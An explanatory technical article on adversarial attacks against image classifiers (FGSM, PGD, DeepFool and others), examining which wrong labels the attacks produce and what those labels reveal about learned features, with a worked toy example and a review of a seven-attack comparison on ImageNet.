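# Which wrong labels adversarial noise gives to images, and what they show about the features models use

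## Image classifiers, adversarial noise and the distance between two labels

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger", "teapot" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights using labelled photographs until the network gets most of the labels right. An adversarial example is a photograph that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives it a wrong label, while a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known example, a network labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

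Research on adversarial attacks usually focuses on how often they work and how to stop them. The wrong label an attack produces should also give some information about the features a network uses, though it might mean very little. A network that labels tigers as jaguars when noise is added might be relying on patterned coats, whereas one that labels them as teapots must be relying on something harder to guess.

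### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches the network as a long list of numbers. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial for programmers, resizes its picture to 224 by 224 pixels. With a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network multiplies, adds and thresholds them through many layers, and the last layer produces one raw score, a logit, for every name on the list. The softmax formula then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

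pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the name with the highest probability, which is always the name with the highest logit. Suppose a toy network can output only three names and gives a tiger photograph a logit of 9 for tiger, 7 for jaguar and 3 for hyena. The probabilities are about 88, 12 and 0.2 percent. The margin is the tiger logit minus the logit of another name, so it is 2 for jaguar and 6 for hyena. The label changes as soon as either margin drops below zero.

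The loss measures a classifier's error during training, and is usually cross-entropy, L = −log p(true class). It is small when the true class has nearly all the probability and grows as that probability shrinks. During training, a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker holds the weights fixed and instead calculates whether slightly increasing each of the image's 150,528 numbers would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These rates of change form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

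This gradient is less neutral about the wrong label than it may appear. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_true), summed over every wrong class i

so each rival pulls on the image in proportion to the probability it already has. In the toy network the jaguar holds about 98 percent of the weight in that sum. An attack that only tries to get away from "tiger" therefore starts out leaning heavily towards the runner-up, unless the hyena's logit happens to respond far more steeply to the pixels.

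### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With x for the image, y for its true class and θ for the weights, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function throws away the steepness and keeps only the direction, so practically every colour value moves up or down by the full amount ε, the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which makes 1/255 of the brightness range the smallest change a file can hold and a natural unit for ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by about 3 percent of the range. (Published figures need some care here. The TensorFlow tutorial stretches brightness to run from −1 to 1, so its ε of 0.01 is about 1.3 of these units, not 2.6.)

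Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such a small change can be enough because its effects add up over many pixel values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If each value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. For 150,528 values and ε = 1/255, that is about 590m. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 1.5m if the weights were equal in size, because most of its effects cancel out.

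"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change possible within a given limit on how much each pixel can change. At a large limit, a quarter of the brightness range, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. The pattern it added did not look to a person like anything to do with 3s or 7s. A human observer therefore cannot tell from the noise why the model gave the wrong label, even though the model's weights can be inspected to see what it relies on.

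FGSM trades precision for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its inventors did not design it to find the smallest change that works. One full-sized step can carry an image straight past the nearest rival class and into another. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

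Here Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish the method in this form. It reports runs on small images, from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single picture. The runs ended with nearly equal losses but widely separated perturbations. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the original gradient, which the simple addition account does not predict. Runs with equal loss can also give different wrong labels, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, not on how the rest is divided among the other classes.

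Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. A targeted attack picks a wrong label t beforehand and changes the image to lower the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). If the attacker chooses "hyena" and the network outputs it, the result shows at most how easily the network can be made to give that label. In an untargeted attack, the wrong label depends on the network and the photograph, so it is more useful for studying the features the network uses.

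All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them can build an adversarial example on their own network and try it on the target. If it fools the target too, it transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues report that adversarial examples often transfer, even between networks with different designs or different training images. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, examples built on an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images so that it resists them) fooled an ordinary network 40.9 percent of the time, while examples built on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6 percent of the time. These error rates count any wrong answer, so they don't show how often the two networks gave the same wrong label.

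### The thousand names

A network can only choose a wrong label from the list it was trained on, which for the tiger is ImageNet's. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a benchmark with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training photographs. The organisers took the categories from WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from general to particular. They allowed no category that is an ancestor of another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" category. Many of the breeds were added in 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 other categories with breeds to test fine distinctions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the list has three categories for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The list is still in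 use, for example in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026).

Because of this lopsidedness, the baseline for a count of wrong labels depends on the animal. A wrong label picked at random for a beagle would be another dog breed 119 times in 999, or 12 percent of the time, so a count of dogs mistaken for other dogs is informative only if it exceeds that figure. The tiger has far fewer relatives. GitHub's *imagenet classes*, a copy of the list, puts it among seven other wild cats: cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion and cheetah. A random wrong label would be one of these less than 1 percent of the time. The label "jaguar" is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although, as we have just seen, an untargeted attack doesn't pick labels at random.

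The benchmark also gives each photograph exactly one correct label, however many things it shows, so some labels counted as wrong name something that is in the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the ordinary errors of GoogLeNet, a leading network of 2014, and attributed 24 percent of them to photographs containing several objects from the benchmark's list.

### Two kinds of closeness

To say that tiger-to-jaguar is a smaller mistake than tiger-to-teapot, one needs a distance between labels. WordNet supplies a distance by meaning. The Wu-Palmer score, which Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed in 1994, finds the deepest ancestor c that two categories a and b share and compares its depth with theirs:

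similarity(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

The tiger's chain of categories in WordNet is entity, physical entity, object, whole, living thing, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore, feline, big cat, tiger. Counting "entity" as depth 1, the tiger is at depth 15. The jaguar is also at 15, and the two share "big cat" at 14, so their similarity score is (2 × 14)/(15 + 15), or 0.93. A score of 1 would mean the same category. The score never falls to zero, because even a tiger and a teapot share the first four categories, from "entity" to "whole".

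Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, use a related measure, which in its simplest form counts the levels from the true class up to the ancestor it shares with the predicted class (one for tiger and jaguar). They argue that a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and neck should confuse them with flamingos or cranes, whereas one that relies on the grass behind the bird might answer "lion". Across 75 models, they found that those with smaller mistakes by this measure also did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is decent, if indirect, evidence that wrong labels reflect what a network has learned. But it concerns mistakes on ordinary photographs, and the inference may not hold for adversarial examples, where someone has deliberately searched for the mistake.

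There is no agreed formula for how alike two classes look. One can ask people which animals look alike, measure distances between a network's internal responses to two pictures, or check what a classifier confuses without any attack. The second method is a popular stand-in for human perception, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples had discredited it, since two images that look identical can produce very different responses. As an example of the third, a results page from the University of Tokyo shows a classifier's five best guesses for one leopard photograph, which were jaguar, leopard, cheetah, snow leopard and tiger, in that order. Using a network's own confusions as the measure makes the test partly circular, because an attack that tends to produce the runner-up label will seem to follow "visual similarity" whatever the runner-up looks like to us.

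For big cats the two kinds of closeness mostly agree, so a tiger labelled jaguar cannot tell them apart. The hyena can.

WordNet defines the hyena as a "doglike nocturnal mammal", and CSC's *WordNet* lists it directly under "canid, canine". Infoplease's *Synonyms of hyena* gives the same grouping and credits it to WordNet 3.0, the version ImageNet uses according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018). ImageNet's class list follows the order of WordNet's identification numbers, as Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* explains, so the hyena comes between the African hunting dog and the red fox. Zoologists disagree with grouping hyenas with canids. Hyenas look like dogs, but they are more closely related to civets and cats, according to Infoplease's encyclopedia entry, and biologists put all three in one suborder, the cat-like carnivores.

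The hyena is at depth 14 in WordNet, and the closest category it shares with the tiger is "carnivore", at depth 12. Their Wu-Palmer score is 24/29, or 0.83. If WordNet had a level for cat-like carnivores above both felines and hyenas, the score would rise to 26/30, or 0.87. The metric therefore counts tiger-to-hyena as a slightly larger error than biology would. Its scores for other animals are just as coarse. The lynx, which is a cat, scores 0.84 against the tiger. The timber wolf scores 0.80, lower than the hyena only because WordNet has one more level between "canine" and "timber wolf". Differences of a few hundredths are probably too small to support any conclusion. Neither hierarchy records that most hyena species have striped coats, which a network that relies on texture could well pick up.

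Adversarial noise could make a network label a tiger as a jaguar, a snow leopard or a hyena for several reasons. The wrong class may look like the true one, in which case people should find the same pairs easy to confuse and different networks should tend to choose the same wrong labels. The noise may also add features that people cannot see but that are associated with the wrong class in real photographs. The label could then seem absurd to a person and still recur across networks. A third possibility is that the label is an accident of one network, caused by its random starting weights and where its class boundaries happen to lie near that photograph, in which case a retrained copy would give a different label. More than one of these explanations can be true, possibly even for the same photograph.

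## A gradient-sign attack on a tiger, worked through

An untargeted attack tends to push an image towards classes to which the model already gives some probability, so the wrong label depends partly on how the attack works.

### The pull of each rival

The weighting by probability comes out of the softmax formula. Written into the cross-entropy loss, with y for the true class, it gives

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

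Now differentiate with respect to the image. The first term gives −∇z_y. The logarithm gives a sum of the gradients ∇zⱼ, each multiplied by exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), and that fraction is just the probability pⱼ. So

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y

The probabilities add up to 1, which means that ∇z_y equals Σⱼ pⱼ∇z_y, and the two parts combine:

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_y)

The true class contributes nothing because its bracket is zero. For every other class, the bracket is the direction that raises that class's score fastest relative to the true class's, and pⱼ is that direction's weight. A class with a probability of 5 percent gets fifty times the weight of a class at 0.1 percent.

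FGSM uses only the signs of this sum's components, so the sum's overall size does not matter. Even when a network gives "tiger" a probability of 99.9 percent, the classes it ranks second and third still steer the attack, despite having almost no probability.

### Four pixels of an invented tiger

This example uses a network with four classes and a photograph with four pixels. All the numbers are invented, because there seems to be no published attack that made a network label a tiger photograph as a jaguar, a snow leopard and a hyena.

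The pixel columns give the amount by which each rival's logit gains on the tiger's when that pixel rises by one unit.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 8 | 93.4% | | | | |
| Jaguar | 5 | 4.7% | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Snow leopard | 4 | 1.7% | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Hyena | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Multiplying each row by its probability and adding up the columns gives a gradient of about (0.115, 0.085, −0.034, 0.034). For the third and fourth pixels, the snow leopard's terms have the opposite sign to the jaguar's and the hyena's, but the sums take the jaguar's sign because the jaguar is more probable. The sign vector is (+, +, −, +), so FGSM brightens pixels 1, 2 and 4 by ε and darkens pixel 3 by ε.

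For each unit of ε, the jaguar score then gains 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 on the tiger score. The snow leopard score gains 1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the hyena score gains 8. The jaguar score starts 3 below the tiger score and equals it at ε = 0.6. The hyena score starts 6 below the tiger score, passes it at ε = 0.75 and passes the jaguar score at ε = 1.

| ε | Tiger | Jaguar | Snow leopard | Hyena | Label |
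|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | Tiger |
| 0.5 | 56.4% | 34.2% | 1.7% | 7.6% | Tiger |
| 0.8 | 19.0% | 51.8% | 0.8% | 28.4% | Jaguar |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 81.6% | Hyena |

The same photograph, network and direction of attack give two different wrong labels, depending only on ε. At a small ε, the label is the class that started with a higher score, while at a large ε it is the class whose score rises fastest, even if that class was unlikely before the attack. The hyena had 3.5 percent of the rivals' combined probability and almost no influence on the attack's direction, but its score rises faster than the jaguar's because its weights have the same signs and are mostly larger.

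The outcome is also sensitive to small changes in the logits. If the snow leopard's logit were 5.3 instead of 4, the snow leopard would be the runner-up, and the signs on pixels 3 and 4 would flip. The snow leopard would then gain 5 per unit of ε and pass the tiger at 0.54, while the jaguar would gain only 1 and the hyena would gain nothing at any ε. The network would still assign tiger a probability of about 89 percent on the clean photograph. The snow leopard's logit could plausibly differ by 1.3 between two photographs of the same tiger taken a second apart.

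A targeted attack can also produce a label that an untargeted attack never does. With the original logits, the untargeted attack never produces the label "snow leopard", but an attack that targets it brightens pixel 3, darkens pixel 4 and produces the label at ε = 0.8.

For a real tiger, the runner-up would instead probably be "tiger cat", an ImageNet category that WordNet defines as a striped domestic cat. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), photographs of tigers make up a significant portion of that category in both the training and validation images. A network trained on those photographs is likely to give "tiger cat" some probability for any tiger. If an attack then produced "tiger cat", the label would reflect mislabeled images at least as much as the network's use of stripes.

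### Why random noise does so much less

Random noise of the same size would brighten or darken each of the four pixels by ε with equal probability, giving sixteen possible patterns. At ε = 0.7, only the pattern FGSM computes changes the label. If the photograph had eight pixels, with the same four weights repeated, and ε were halved to 0.35, FGSM would move the logits just as far, but only one random pattern in 256 would change the label. In a photograph with 150,528 values, the share of random patterns that match FGSM's pattern this closely is effectively zero.

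Training on random noise also does little to protect a network from FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and FGSM still caused errors on 86.2 percent of test images, compared with 89.4 percent for a network trained without noise. Training on images made with FGSM lowered the error rate to 17.9 percent. They point out that random noise in many cases lowers the loss.

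### How far the straight lines hold

The toy network is linear, so its weights are the same for every image. In a deep network, the equivalent weights change with the image, because many units output zero until their input passes a threshold and then increase linearly with it. The logits change linearly with the image until a unit switches on or off, which changes their slopes. The jaguar's row of weights in a real network would therefore apply only to images very close to one photograph.

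Goodfellow and colleagues checked how quickly the lines bend by moving an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting all ten logits. The plots consist of long straight pieces, and the network keeps the same wrong label over wide ranges of ε. To compare wrong labels across models, they trained a deep network and a simple linear classifier on the digits and tested both on adversarial examples built for the deep network. When both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent expected by chance. A third classifier, which is far from linear because it responds to an image's distance from stored reference points, matched the deep network in 54.3 percent of shared mistakes.

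That agreement is hard to explain if wrong labels are accidents of a single network. Goodfellow and his co-authors suggest that networks trained on the same images all come to resemble the same linear classifier, but they concede that this does not explain every shared mistake. Agreement is also easier to get with ten digits, since each digit resembles only a few others.

The linear explanation fits ImageNet less well. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation photographs with Inception v3, a Google network. Changing each pixel by 2/255, the smallest amount they tried, halved the share of correct labels. Accuracy then changed little up to 32/255 and approached zero only near 128/255, where the noise hides the picture from people too. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*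 (2018), gives error rates of around 63 to 69 percent for changes between 2/255 and 32/255.

This plateau could not last in a linear network, where the FGSM direction always raises at least one rival label's score relative to the correct label's. Every photograph would lose its label at some ε, and many more should lose it when ε is sixteen times larger. The plateau suggests that the gradient at the clean photograph stops being a good guide quite early, perhaps within a step or two of 1/255. Beyond that, the label FGSM produces depends on nonlinearities in the network that this gradient gives no information about.

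An attack on a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog, shows the bending in more detail. readloud's *Adversarial Attack with FGSM (Fast Gradient Signed Method)*, a set of notes for programmers, runs this attack on ResNet-50, a standard network, and prints the top five labels at each ε. It also reruns TensorFlow's tutorial attack on a Labrador, using the smaller network MobileNetV2. The table converts the ε values for both attacks to steps of 1/255.

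| Photograph | ε, in steps of 1/255 | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed | 0 | Samoyed | 87.3% |
| Samoyed | 2.6 | West Highland white terrier | 43.4% |
| Samoyed | 12.8 | West Highland white terrier | 92.2% |
| Samoyed | 25.5 | West Highland white terrier | 97.5% |
| Samoyed | 51 | West Highland white terrier | 50.0% |
| Labrador | 0 | Labrador retriever | 41.8% |
| Labrador | 1.3 | Saluki | 13.1% |
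| Labrador | 12.8 | Weimaraner | 15.1% |
| Labrador | 19.1 | Weimaraner | 16.6% |

The difference between two classes' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can use the printed probabilities to check whether that difference grows linearly with ε. A straight line through the first two Samoyed readings would put the terrier's logit at least 149 above the Samoyed's at the largest ε, but the actual lead is 3.1. Some of the shortfall comes from clipping, since white fur cannot get much brighter, but probably not most of it. "White wolf", "ice bear" and "Arctic fox" are also among the five best guesses at the largest ε, as is "Samoyed", which could not have returned to the list if the weights were fixed.

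### What the attack did to a panda and some dogs

For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet and an ε of 0.007. The network labelled the clean photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent probability and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. They describe 0.007 as the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts the file to its own scale. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say it is slightly smaller than that step, and so too small for an ordinary file to store. Both descriptions fit if the scale runs from −1 to 1, where one step is 0.0078.

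"Gibbon" is an odd label for the altered panda photograph. ImageNet's categories include four bears and the red panda, all more closely related to the giant panda than any ape is, and black bears look a little like giant pandas. If networks fell back on the animal nearest in meaning or general appearance, a bear would have been a more likely label. Goodfellow and his co-authors did not publish GoogLeNet's other labels for the clean photograph, so we can't tell whether "gibbon" already ranked second. Although the panda is the most famous adversarial example, we can learn almost nothing from it alone about what wrong labels mean.

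When GoogLeNet received only the sign pattern, without the panda, its best guess was "nematode", a kind of worm, at 8.2 percent. So the network did not recognise the noise as a gibbon on its own. The toy tiger shows how this can happen even in a linear network. At ε = 0.8, the network labels the altered tiger "jaguar", but the same noise on a blank image whose four logits start out equal would give "hyena", because the hyena's logit gains most from it. Similarly, the gibbon may have had a higher logit than the nematode on the panda image before the noise was added. Another possibility is that GoogLeNet responds to the noise completely differently when it is added to the panda.

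Networks also tend to have default labels for noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For 93.4 percent of the images, the network assigned more than half of its probability to a single category. Of these, 49.7 percent were labeled "frog," and none were labeled airplane, car, horse, ship or truck. A wrong label at a large ε may therefore come partly from such a default rather than from the photograph.

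The Labrador's label may change from Saluki to Weimaraner for the same reason the tiger's changes from jaguar to hyena, with the Saluki ahead at first and the Weimaraner gaining faster, but this is uncertain. The change happens somewhere between 1.3 and 12.8 steps, where the Inception results suggest the lines are no longer straight. The probabilities are also very low. The Saluki is the top label with only 13 percent, and another breed could have been just behind it. An attack report that gives only the top label leaves this out, and the tutorial's pictures show just one label for each ε.

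In the Samoyed example, readloud's program passes the network's raw logits to a PyTorch function that is meant for log-probabilities. The loss is therefore the negative of the Samoyed logit, and the sum over rival classes disappears from the gradient. This mistake is useful because the attack pushes the picture away from "Samoyed" without targeting any other class.

The clean photograph's runners-up were Pomeranian, white wolf, keeshond and Eskimo dog. At the smallest ε, none of these was among the top five guesses, which were West Highland white terrier, Scotch terrier, wallaby, cairn and Angora rabbit. This is what we would expect if runners-up usually owe much of their success to their weight in the gradient. The top guess was still a fluffy white dog, even though this attack did not favour classes the network already rated as likely, so such an advantage cannot explain the visual similarity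 here. However, this is only one photograph, and nobody ran the attack with the correct loss for comparison. Repeating the comparison on a few thousand images would take little compute and would help show how much of the similarity comes from the attack.

Other published demonstrations mostly fit the same pattern. MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification* applies FGSM to a golden retriever and gets "Saluki"; an earlier version of the page got "Labrador retriever". MathWorks warns that its algorithm includes some randomness, so results may differ between runs, and that an untargeted attack may well turn one kind of dog into another. It then runs a targeted attack with 30 small steps and a budget of 5/255, and the network labels the retriever "great white shark", as intended. That budget is five times the one that produced "Saluki", and the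 attack took many more steps, so the result does not show whether the smaller budget could also have produced "great white shark".

Kurakin and his co-authors altered a photograph of a washing machine, printed it on paper and pointed a phone at the print. An image-recognition app that they had not used to build the attack mislabelled it, and OpenAI's description of the demonstration gives the label as "safe". Unlike the animal examples, this one separates similar looks from similar meaning, because a washing machine and a safe are both boxes with a door on the front but have little in common by meaning. The panda's noise works less well on networks it was not built for, and Elsayed and colleagues describe its ability to fool them as moderate but limited.

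### Larger mistakes on purpose

Kurakin and colleagues wrote that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. They contrasted this with a benchmark of ten very different categories, where any wrong label is a serious one. They made the remark in passing and gave no count, but the derivation above gives a reason to believe it, since the runner-up for one breed of sled dog is very likely another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) later found that the wrong label was often among the network's five best guesses for the clean photograph.

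To get more dramatic errors, Kurakin and his co-authors proposed the iterative least-likely-class method. It starts by finding the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean photograph,

y_LL = argmin p(y | x)

and then takes small steps that lower the loss for that class, keeping within the budget as PGD does.

Each step changed a value by one brightness level, and the attack ran for 20 steps with a budget of 16/255. In a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually nothing like the true one. For a photo of a dog, it might be "airplane".

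The weights in the gradient now work differently. For a target t, the direction that lowers the loss is Σⱼ pⱼ(∇z_t − ∇zⱼ), and in a confident network the true class has nearly all the probability. The first step therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the true class's, and the runners-up hardly matter. (Four pixels are too few to show this on the tiger. The hyena is its least likely class, and an attack that targets the hyena has the same sign vector as the untargeted one. At ε = 0.8 it would aim for "hyena" and get "jaguar".)

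The least-likely-class attack removed the true label more often than FGSM did. In tests on 102 randomly chosen photographs for each setting, with a budget of 16/255, Inception v3 still labelled 36.3 percent correctly after FGSM and 1.0 percent after the least-likely-class attack. The gap was wider for the network's five best guesses, which included the true class for 58.8 percent of the photographs after FGSM and 1.0 percent after the least-likely-class attack. Roughly a third of the photographs mislabelled after FGSM therefore still had the true class among the five best guesses. These figures don't show how often the network gave the attack's target label.

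After being printed and photographed with a phone, the least-likely-class images were less likely to keep fooling the network than the FGSM images. With the same limit on the noise, 72.2 percent of the least-likely-class images that had fooled the network went back to their correct label, compared with 12.5 percent of the FGSM images. Part of the difference comes from taking many small steps, because 40.4 percent went back for an untargeted attack with equally many steps. The rest presumably comes from aiming for a specific label. Noise that changes a dog's label to "airplane" seems to depend on finer detail than noise that only has to change it to something other than "dog", and a printer and a camera lens blur that detail. If anything, 72.2 percent underestimates how many of the distant labels disappeared, because a photograph that went from "airplane" to the wrong breed of dog would still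 count as fooled.

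## Seven attacks compared by how far the label moves

The panda, the Samoyed and the Labrador are single photographs, and their wrong labels may not be typical. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) compared seven attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that had been classified correctly before the attack. They used four networks designed between 2012 and 2015 (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), so the results are for an older generation of classifiers.

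At the time, people compared attacks almost entirely by fooling rate, the share of photographs whose label changes. A tiger labelled "jaguar" and a tiger labelled "teapot" count equally towards it. Mopuri and colleagues proposed three ways to measure how big the mistakes were. Three of the seven attacks they compared are FGSM, PGD and the least-likely-class attack. The other four need a short introduction, because how each one works largely determines which labels it can produce.

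### The other four attacks

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*, searches for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. It treats the network as linear near the photograph and works out how far away each rival class k is:

distance(k) = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is how fast the rival's score can gain on the true class's score as the image changes. DeepFool moves the image straight towards the nearest rival, recomputes the gradients and repeats this until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2 percent to make sure the image has crossed the boundary.

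On the toy tiger from the previous section, the distances are 3/√7 = 1.13 for the jaguar, 6/4 = 1.50 for the hyena and 4/√7 = 1.51 for the snow leopard. DeepFool therefore produces "jaguar" and stops, with the jaguar at 46 percent probability and the tiger at 43 percent. FGSM at ε = 1.5 produced "hyena" and left the tiger third, with 0.2 percent. No DeepFool setting would produce "hyena" here, because the attack stops as soon as it crosses the first boundary.

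The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also looks for a small change, but it aims for a chosen label. It minimises the size of the change plus c times a penalty that is zero once the network gives that label, and it searches for the best value of c. The paper tests the attack on random targets, the easiest target and the hardest target. In one extreme case, the attack changed Inception v3's labels by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

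A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the labels of most photographs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built theirs by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed on a photograph, they added the smallest change that would fool the network, then trimmed the total back to the budget. With a budget of 10/255, their pattern for GoogLeNet changed the labels of 78.9 percent of the validation photographs. The seventh attack, GD-UAP, builds a universal pattern without any photographs by maximising the network's internal responses at every layer.

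### How far the true label falls

The first measure is FR@K, the fooling rate at rank K, which is the share of photographs whose original label is no longer among the network's K highest-scoring labels. At K = 1 it is the ordinary fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues calculated FR@K for values of K from 1 to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. This area appears to run from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that the original label always fell out of the top hundred. Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack*, had already proposed recording the original label's rank after the attack and the new label's rank before it.

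| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Least-likely-class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, no photographs | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

DeepFool almost always swapped the first and second labels. In 10,000 photographs it never pushed the original label below third place. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave similar results, although Mopuri and colleagues chose a variant meant to push the original label as far down as possible. They report that larger optimisation steps made the attack more damaging by all three measures but visibly distorted the pictures, so the attack's low score depends partly on their settings.

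PGD pushed the original label down further than the least-likely-class attack did on every network, even though the least-likely-class attack aims for the most remote label available. The gradient formulas suggest why. In an untargeted attack, the true class's logit has a weight of p_y − 1. Once the attack has fooled the network, p_y is close to zero and the weight stays near −1, so every remaining step of PGD pushes the logit down further. In the targeted attack, the weight is only p_y, so the push weakens as soon as another label takes over.

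FGSM's scores vary far more between networks than PGD's. FGSM scored 0.70 on CaffeNet and 0.19 on ResNet-152, while PGD scored 0.79 and 0.71. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the later networks to better architectures and to training techniques that limit overfitting. But because PGD's score fell so little, it seems more likely that a single gradient is a worse guide to the deeper network, as it was for Inception v3, than that the deeper network is much harder to fool.

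A bigger problem with the comparison is that the attacks did not make changes of the same size. FGSM, PGD and the universal attacks could change each value by up to 10 out of 255, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had no such limit but kept their changes small. If FGSM moves all 150,528 values by 10, the change has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 3,900. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the average length of a validation photograph as about 50,000, so FGSM's change is roughly 8 percent of the photograph's length. DeepFool's inventors report an average of 0.19 percent on GoogLeNet. By this rough calculation, FGSM's noise was about 40 times larger than DeepFool's.

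The small size of DeepFool's mistakes may therefore have little to do with the features it exploits. On the toy tiger, FGSM also produces "jaguar" and leaves "tiger" in second place if ε is just above 0.6. A fairer comparison would use the smallest ε at which FGSM or PGD changes each photograph's label. In an example from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool and FGSM both change the label of a whale photograph to "turtle".

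### Distance in meaning

Falling to rank 50 says nothing about which label took over. For that, Mopuri and colleagues used the Wu-Palmer score described earlier. Their measure, QI-Wup, counts a changed label as a large error of meaning if its score against the original label is below 0.7:

QI-Wup = 1 if similarity(old label, new label) < 0.7, and 0 otherwise

They call the average over all photographs mean semantic confusion. They chose 0.7 because about 95 percent of ImageNet's category pairs score below it, so an attack that picked wrong labels at random would have a mean semantic confusion of about 0.95.

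The threshold is more lenient for some animals than its name suggests. For a tiger, "jaguar" (0.93), "hyena" (0.83) and "zebra" (22/30, or 0.73) all count as small errors. The closest WordNet category that tigers and zebras share is "placental", but both animals are so deep in the hierarchy that their score is still high. QI-Wup registers an error only when the tiger is labelled as something like a bird or a teapot.

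Mopuri and colleagues published the scores only as charts, but they describe the order. The two universal attacks consistently caused more large errors of meaning than the others. Among attacks that compute new noise for each photograph, the least-likely-class attack caused the most, as expected, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner generally caused the fewest. FGSM and PGD caused more than those two, even though neither aims for a distant label. FGSM did so despite having a lower fooling rate than some other attacks.

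The toy tiger example makes this less surprising. At a large budget, the class whose logit grew fastest became the label, and that class need not be close in meaning to the original.

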